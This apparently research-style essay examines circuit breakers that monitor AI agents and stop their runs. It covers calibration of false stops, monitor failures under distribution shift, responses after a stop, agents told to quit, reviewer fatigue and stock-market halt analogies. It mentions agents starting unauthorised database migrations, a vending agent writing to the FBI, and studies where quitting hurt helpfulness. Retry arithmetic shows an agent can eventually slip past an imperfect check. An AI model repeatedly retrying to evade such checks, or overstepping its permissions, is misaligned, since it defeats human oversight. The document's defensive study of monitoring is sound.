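With too little data, E-valuator sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a rule that limits missed violations instead of false stops, so it blocks every action when it has too few examples.

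### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. They calibrated it on 20% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, using 50 random splits. On all six datasets, the average false-stop rate stayed within every limit they tried.

These are the results on HotpotQA, with permission to stop up to 40% of successful runs:

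| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own scores | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio with the theoretical limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other method that stayed within the limit. But it stopped nearly a third of the successful runs, which few operators would accept.

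On one dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original, with 84% of the tokens. By the formula of Liang and colleagues, tokens per correct answer fell by about 11% in the first result and only 2% in the second, not counting those used by the verifier. The study's verifiers had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and better ones should improve these results.

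A strict limit on false alarms can cause a breaker to miss nearly everything it is meant to catch. Gao tested monitors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires a robot monitor to stay below a chosen false-alarm rate and to catch a chosen share of failures before they happen. If no threshold can meet both targets, the operator learns this before using the monitor. The paper also calculates a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is right, which an operator can compare directly with *C* / (*C* + *H*).

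### What breaks the guarantee

Like Sentinel's guarantee, E-valuator's covers only new runs from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Several studies have measured what happens when the tasks change:

- **Coding tasks.** Liang and colleagues set a threshold to stop 5% of successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped 1.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. They suggest that longer runs on Pro, which receive more checks, may be part of the reason. The typical successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which means four checks instead of three, so changes in the scores themselves probably mattered more.
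- **Hidden instructions.** Gao's monitors had a false-alarm budget of 10%, but the two main ones raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases.
- **Unfamiliar robot tasks.** The false-alarm target of Podolinsky and colleagues held in 40–86% of the experiments for which they had certified a threshold, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. On familiar tasks, it held every time.

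A threshold with a large safety margin can still meet its target in a new setting. *CARE* (2026) moved thresholds between datasets in a system that checks medical summaries for missing information. The error rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had performed much better than the target, which left room for the error rate to rise. An operator could get a similar margin by calibrating for a 2% false-stop rate when 5% is acceptable, but the breaker would then miss more failures.

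The guarantee gives the operator no sign that its assumption has failed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case with systems that classify network traffic and give a set of plausible answers. On traffic from a different dataset, two models' top answers were still right 77–78% of the time, but none of the sets built with the old threshold contained the right answer.

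Recalibrating can help, depending on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that answers some requests and declines others. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the system's accuracy on the requests it answered fell to 75%. Adjusting for the new mix restored accuracy to 94%, but the share of requests it answered fell to 46%. When the right answers to the same kinds of request changed, recalibrating on new labelled examples helped only if the change was small. After a larger change, the recalibrated system declined every request.

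#### A changed model

Liang and colleagues trained their monitor on runs by GPT models and then used it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At step 8 on SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.627 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 for Claude. They set a new threshold using 76 successful Claude runs. The monitor then stopped none of Claude's runs on Verified, of which 326 succeeded and 99 failed. On Pro it stopped 8.4% of successful runs, above the 5% target. They did not test keeping the old threshold after a company updates its agent.

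#### An agent that adapts

Stopped agents never continued in E-valuator's experiments, so the results don't show what happens when an agent reacts to the breaker. For example, when Claude Code's agent looks for another way after a block, its later actions come from a situation that did not occur in the calibration runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* warns that such drift within a run can void the paper's own guarantee. None of these studies measured how much an adapting agent changes the false-stop rate.

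The breaker also makes its own recalibration harder, because once it ends a run, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded. If the operator recalibrates using only the runs that finished, the most unusual successes will be missing, and the new threshold will be too strict. One solution is to let a random share of the runs that trip the breaker continue in a closed copy of the environment, where they can't do damage.

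### Who bears the false stops

A breaker can meet an overall limit on false stops and still stop a large share of good runs on less common tasks. Suppose it wrongly stops 2% of good runs on routine tasks, which make up 90% of the work, and 32% on the rest. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%, which meets a 5% limit.

Gao found that false alarms can be concentrated in a few groups of tasks. An operator can set a separate limit for each group, but each limit needs its own calibration data. With α and δ at 5%, twenty groups would need at least 1,180 successful runs in total. Several of the task groups in Gao's tests were too small to calibrate separately.

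#### Unusual but valid tasks

Several measurements suggest that breakers make more false stops on unusual tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a safety check that compares texts for similarity. During calibration, its threshold raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies. When the researchers changed the wording of the tasks and the format of the sources, the check flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's. Agia and colleagues found that unfamiliar box sizes similarly increased false alarms in three of the robot detectors they tested.

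In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models monitored the training of other models and raised an alarm if they expected it to fail. The monitors cited the training run's settings in 77% of false alarms and 50% of correct early alarms, which relied more on how the training was going. This suggests that the monitors sometimes mistook an unusual set-up for a faulty one. The study covered training runs, not agents, but a breaker that judges an agent by how odd its task looks could make the same mistake.

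#### Exploratory work

An agent that searches for a bug or tests a scientific hypothesis should try different things, and many of its attempts should fail. Many breakers check for these same signs. Chen and colleagues' rules, for example, count tool errors and repeated failed actions.

No study here compares false-stop rates on exploratory and routine work. The closest evidence is that agents often succeed by different routes. In Mehta's tests, a breaker that required consistent actions would have blocked more than half of Llama's correct work, but much less of Claude's. Those tests used short factual questions, and open-ended research may produce more variation.

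#### Under-represented users

None of these studies reports false stops by users' language, disability, profession or any other personal characteristic, so they provide no evidence on whether some groups are wrongly stopped more often. Such a difference could go unnoticed. If a group accounts for 2% of successful runs, a random calibration set of 59 such runs has a 30% chance of including none from that group. The breaker could then stop every run from the group and add only two percentage points to the overall false-stop rate, which might still be within a 5% limit.

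An operator can check each group for false stops by having people review a sample of its stopped runs, including groups too small to affect the average. If a group has no false stops among 59 successful runs, the operator can be 95% confident that its true false-stop rate is no higher than about 5%. With only ten successful runs and no false stops, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

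## What should happen after a stop

How much harm a false stop does depends largely on what the breaker does next. If it samples the agent's next action again, a false stop wastes a few seconds of computing. If it ends the run, the operator may lose hours of work. These are the main responses, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the action again | An action that the agent has proposed but not yet taken | Little by itself, but a bad action gets another chance to pass |
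| Ask the user | Someone who is available and understands the question | The user's time and attention |
| Restrict the agent to reading | Tools that separate reading from changing things | Work with a deadline |
| Pause the run | A saved state and a person on call | Anything half-finished |
| Roll back | Saved states and reversible actions | Correct work, including other people's changes since the save |
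| End the run | Someone to clean up afterwards | All unfinished work |

Sampling again needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in March, and the agent keeps proposing them. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83^*n*

which is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. A reviewer that blocks an action once will probably block a similar one, so the real figures should be lower. Even so, an agent that can retry forever has a good chance of eventually getting past an imperfect check.

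Read-only access suits an agent that has misunderstood something it could look up. Under that restriction, the vending agent could have kept checking its inventory until the goods arrived, but it couldn't have written to the FBI. The operator has to define reading carefully, because an agent can send private data out in the address of a web page it requests.

Conditions can change while a run is paused, so an agent that was about to book a flight should check the price again before it resumes. Rollback can restore a file but not unsend an email. Vasudev and colleagues found that it can also make an agent less successful on question-answering tasks. Anything the agent started, such as a scheduled job or a sub-agent, may keep running after the run ends.

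### A migration stopped halfway

One entry in Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour concerns attempted migrations on a live database. A migration moves data from one system to another or changes how a system stores it. An agent shouldn't start one without permission, but stopping one partway can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 100,000 customer accounts to a new database. The agent works in batches of 1,000, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. It will switch the website to the new database after the last batch. The breaker trips after 40 batches.

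The website still reads the old database, so 40,000 customers can't log in. Switching to the new database now would lock out the other 60,000 instead. If the agent had never started, everyone could log in, and if it finishes correctly, everyone will be able to.

Waiting for an engineer would add two hours of lockout at $10,000 an hour, or $20,000. Letting a faulty migration finish would add $60,000 in repairs. By the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *c*, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 20,000 / 60,000, or 33%. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a stopped run had a 19% chance of failing. At that rate, the company should let the agent finish.

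The company can avoid this choice by designing the migration differently:

1. The agent copies the accounts without deleting the originals, so the website can keep using the old database.
2. Each batch is an all-or-nothing transaction, which means that the database applies every change in the batch or none of them. If the breaker interrupts batch 41, the new database discards the partial batch.
3. After each batch, the agent compares the copies with the originals and records a checkpoint, a state known to be sound. It can resume from there, or an engineer can go back to an earlier checkpoint.
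4. At the end, the agent copies any changes that customers made in the meantime and asks a person to approve the switch.

Now a stop after batch 40 locks nobody out and costs perhaps $200 of an engineer's time. A faulty migration is also easier to repair, because the originals are still there. If that cuts the loss from $60,000 to $5,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%, so the same 19% alarm justifies a pause.

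One transaction for all 100,000 accounts would leave even less behind after a stop. But it might block other changes to the database for as long as it ran, and an error in the last account would undo the whole job. A transaction also covers only the database. If the agent emails each customer when their account moves, a rollback can't recall the 40,000 emails already sent, so the agent should wait until after the switch to email customers.

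The breaker must also be able to identify safe stopping points. If the next command would delete the live database, the breaker has to block it at once. If it trips because the agent's plans have become inconsistent, it can usually let the current batch finish before halting the agent.

### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can also be told to stop when it is unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* on 12 model set-ups, using 144 scenarios from the ToolEmu test. In each scenario, a user makes an innocent request but leaves out something important. A language model simulates the agent's tools, which include bank accounts, medical records and door locks, and sets up situations in which the agent is likely to go wrong.

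Bonagiri and colleagues gave each model three versions of its instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit at any time. The third said the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, but must not quit if a safe action was available or if it could safely find out more.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the first set of instructions, the agent picks the first address. With the second, it notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. With the third, it stops and asks the user which address is right.

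Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are some of the results for the first and third versions:

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, no mention of quitting | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Runs it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
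| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12, the third version raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome.

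Helpfulness fell very slightly on average, but proprietary and open models differed. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness score. The six open models became slightly more helpful on average, and all but Qwen 3 8B hardly quit.

The scoring also favours quitting, because the safety score depends on the actions an agent took. An agent that stops before doing anything risky gets full marks, even if stopping does harm. For example, one of the simulated tools dispatches emergency services, and an agent that quit before sending an ambulance could score 3 for safety, although its helpfulness score should suffer. Quitting halfway through the first version of the migration would also do harm, because it would leave 40,000 customers locked out.

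Every scenario was also a trap, so the study can't show how often these agents would quit ordinary tasks. Most of the agents weren't very helpful to begin with, so quitting could only reduce their helpfulness a little. GPT-5 started with much higher scores on both measures, improved less in safety and seldom quit. All these models are now old, and current ones might respond differently.

Still, adding a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort. The Bitcoin example shows the best use of such instructions: instead of abandoning the task, the agent asks a specific question that the user can answer in a few seconds. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents to choose between asking for clarification, asking for permission and quitting. An outside breaker is still necessary because a confidently wrong agent won't detect a reason to stop.

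### The people who receive the alarm

Asking a person helps only if that person considers the question. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw one command that was clearly dangerous. Testers rejected about 17% of these dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

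Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, the testers rejected only six, so adding a tired reviewer to an automatic check may achieve little. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing a feature of its own product. The study measured responses to a dangerous command hidden among routine prompts, and people may pay more attention to a rare alarm that explains what is wrong.

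A low rejection rate could greatly reduce a breaker's benefit. In the example of 1,000 runs, the breaker stopped 173 good runs and 40 of the 50 failing ones. At five minutes each, those 213 stops would take a reviewer nearly 18 hours. If the reviewer rejected failing runs at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, they would end only about five of the 40. The breaker and reviewer together would therefore end about 11% of all failing runs, even though the breaker detected 80%.

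People who see too many prompts also turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks. A breaker with too many false stops can therefore leave operators with no protection, because they may turn it off.

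Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect how users want the work done rather than any danger, but the difference still suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one command. For the migration, the agent could ask once before the first batch and once before the switch, instead of asking about each of the 100 batches.

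None of the results here show how many alarms a reviewer can judge well in a day. An operator could measure this by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and recording how often reviewers reject them. If the rate falls during a shift, the reviewer is getting too many alarms.

### What happened when stock exchanges halted trading

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. An exchange sets a price band for an individual American share and does not allow trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes. A separate breaker halts the whole market if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% in a day.

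Both came under strain on the morning of 24 August 2015. More than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell by at least 10% in the first 15 minutes, according to the summary of *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a report by staff of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints that summary. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three halts each.

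This was partly because the pauses didn't always give prices time to settle. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a market participant who said five minutes was too short in some cases, so trading resumed and quickly halted again. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the fund halts happened because trading jumped while fewer investors were offering to buy or sell.

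Most of the halts, 60% by the staff's count, also came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*). A breaker that measures only the size of a change can't distinguish a recovery from a collapse. Plan comparison has the same weakness. The Gemini vending agent's return to work after hundreds of useless messages was probably the sharpest change of plan in the whole run.

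The breaker for the whole market never tripped. The published index uses prices from the exchange where each share is listed, and many shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for them. It fell only 5.2%, while a fund that tracks the same companies fell 7.8%. The SEC staff think the old prices probably explain the difference. A breaker for an agent could fail in the same way if it reads an old copy of a file.

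### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Some traders believe that prices are drawn towards the level that triggers a halt, which they call the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a model of how this could happen. Investors can't sell in response to news during a halt, so as one becomes more likely, fewer of them want to hold shares through it. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

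In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that halted the market for 15 minutes after a large fall and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Both levels tripped twice within four trading days, and China suspended the breaker. That fits the magnet effect, but the market might have fallen as far without a breaker.

American evidence comes mainly from March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 set off four market-wide halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, but says it is hard to know what would have happened without one. By contrast, *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts.

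Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied far more cases, 3,271 short interruptions on two European venues. Trading slowed and volatility fell gradually as an interruption approached. This is the strongest evidence against the magnet effect, though it may not settle the question for longer halts, because in the MIT model the danger comes from being unable to sell, and a short interruption prevents selling only briefly.

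Researchers also disagree about how well halts calm a market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the March 2020 halts reduced volatility and did no harm. The group's members came from the exchanges, their industry regulator and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. On three of the four days with halts, the market closed below the 7% level that triggered the halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

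### Where the comparison with agents fails

A market can improve during a halt because people keep reading news and reconsidering prices. A paused agent does nothing, so its history stays the same unless someone corrects it.

A trading halt also leaves little unfinished, because each trade has either happened or not, and investors can keep their shares until the market reopens. But an agent stopped partway through a task may have copied an account without deleting the original, or charged a customer without placing the order.

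The magnet effect depends on people knowing that a halt is close. An agent that can see how near the breaker is to tripping might likewise rush a risky step or split it into smaller ones, though the evidence from markets doesn't show whether agents do this. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the breaker's running score out of the agent's context.

Finally, exchanges can watch a public price with an agreed meaning. There is no such number for an agent's incoherence. A market breaker set at 7% can trip at the wrong moment, but the price has in fact fallen 7%. When an agent's breaker trips, a person still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

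### Restarting

An American exchange once had ten minutes to reopen a paused share before any other trading venue could resume trading it, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) explains. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) removed the other venues' right to do so. The pause now lasts until the exchange that lists the share reopens it, unless a technical fault prevents that exchange from doing so.

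The same principle applies to who may reset an agent's breaker. The operator should give that authority to one person or role, with a deputy for absences. Neither the agent itself nor another agent that has read the same history should be able to reset it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' project continued because one agent passed its notes to another. For a minor stop, such as one that blocks an edit that is easy to undo, the user who asked for the work can approve the edit and let the run continue.

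Time alone is poor evidence that restarting is safe. The person resetting the breaker should know why it tripped and what state the agent left the system in. In the migration, that means checking that all 40 finished batches match the originals and finding out what was wrong with the next one. The operator could also sample the agent's next action several times in an isolated copy of the system. Someone still has to check that the action is correct, because every sample could contain the same mistake.

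Sinha and colleagues found that old mistakes in an agent's history can lead to new ones, so the operator could also restart the agent with a short, corrected account of the task so far. This account should leave out the false beliefs but list every completed action. Otherwise, the agent may repeat an action, such as charging a customer.

A breaker can trip again immediately if its signal still includes inconsistencies from before the stop. Sentinel's running total, for example, would still be above the threshold at the next check. The operator has to reset the total and compare later actions with the corrected plan instead of the old one. Similarly, under the SEC notice, exchanges base the new price band on the reopening price, and they can extend a pause if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price.

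If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening, the price band is initially centered on the limit that caused the pause and is three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds. An operator could likewise briefly raise the disagreement threshold after a restart, because a corrected agent is likely to change course. The check on irreversible actions should stay as strict as before.

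Resetting the signal also lets the agent make more errors before the breaker trips again, so the operator should separately count the trips in each run. The market-wide breaker can halt trading for 15 minutes once after a 7% fall and once after a 13% fall, and it closes the market for the day after a 20% fall. An agent's breaker could ask the user on the first trip, pause for an engineer on the second and end the run at a safe stopping point on the third.

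Sometimes it is better not to restart. If a share is still paused in the last ten minutes of the trading day, its exchange holds the closing auction instead of reopening normal trading. Similarly, an agent with too little time or money left to finish its task should use what remains to reach a checkpoint and record what it has done.

Exchanges and trading firms rehearse halts and restarts. The MWCB Working Group reports that the industry runs four tests a year, and it recommends that important firms join at least one to confirm that they can receive the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards. An agent's operator could similarly trip the breaker at random points in a copy of the migration, restart the agent each time, and check that all 100,000 accounts arrive intact.
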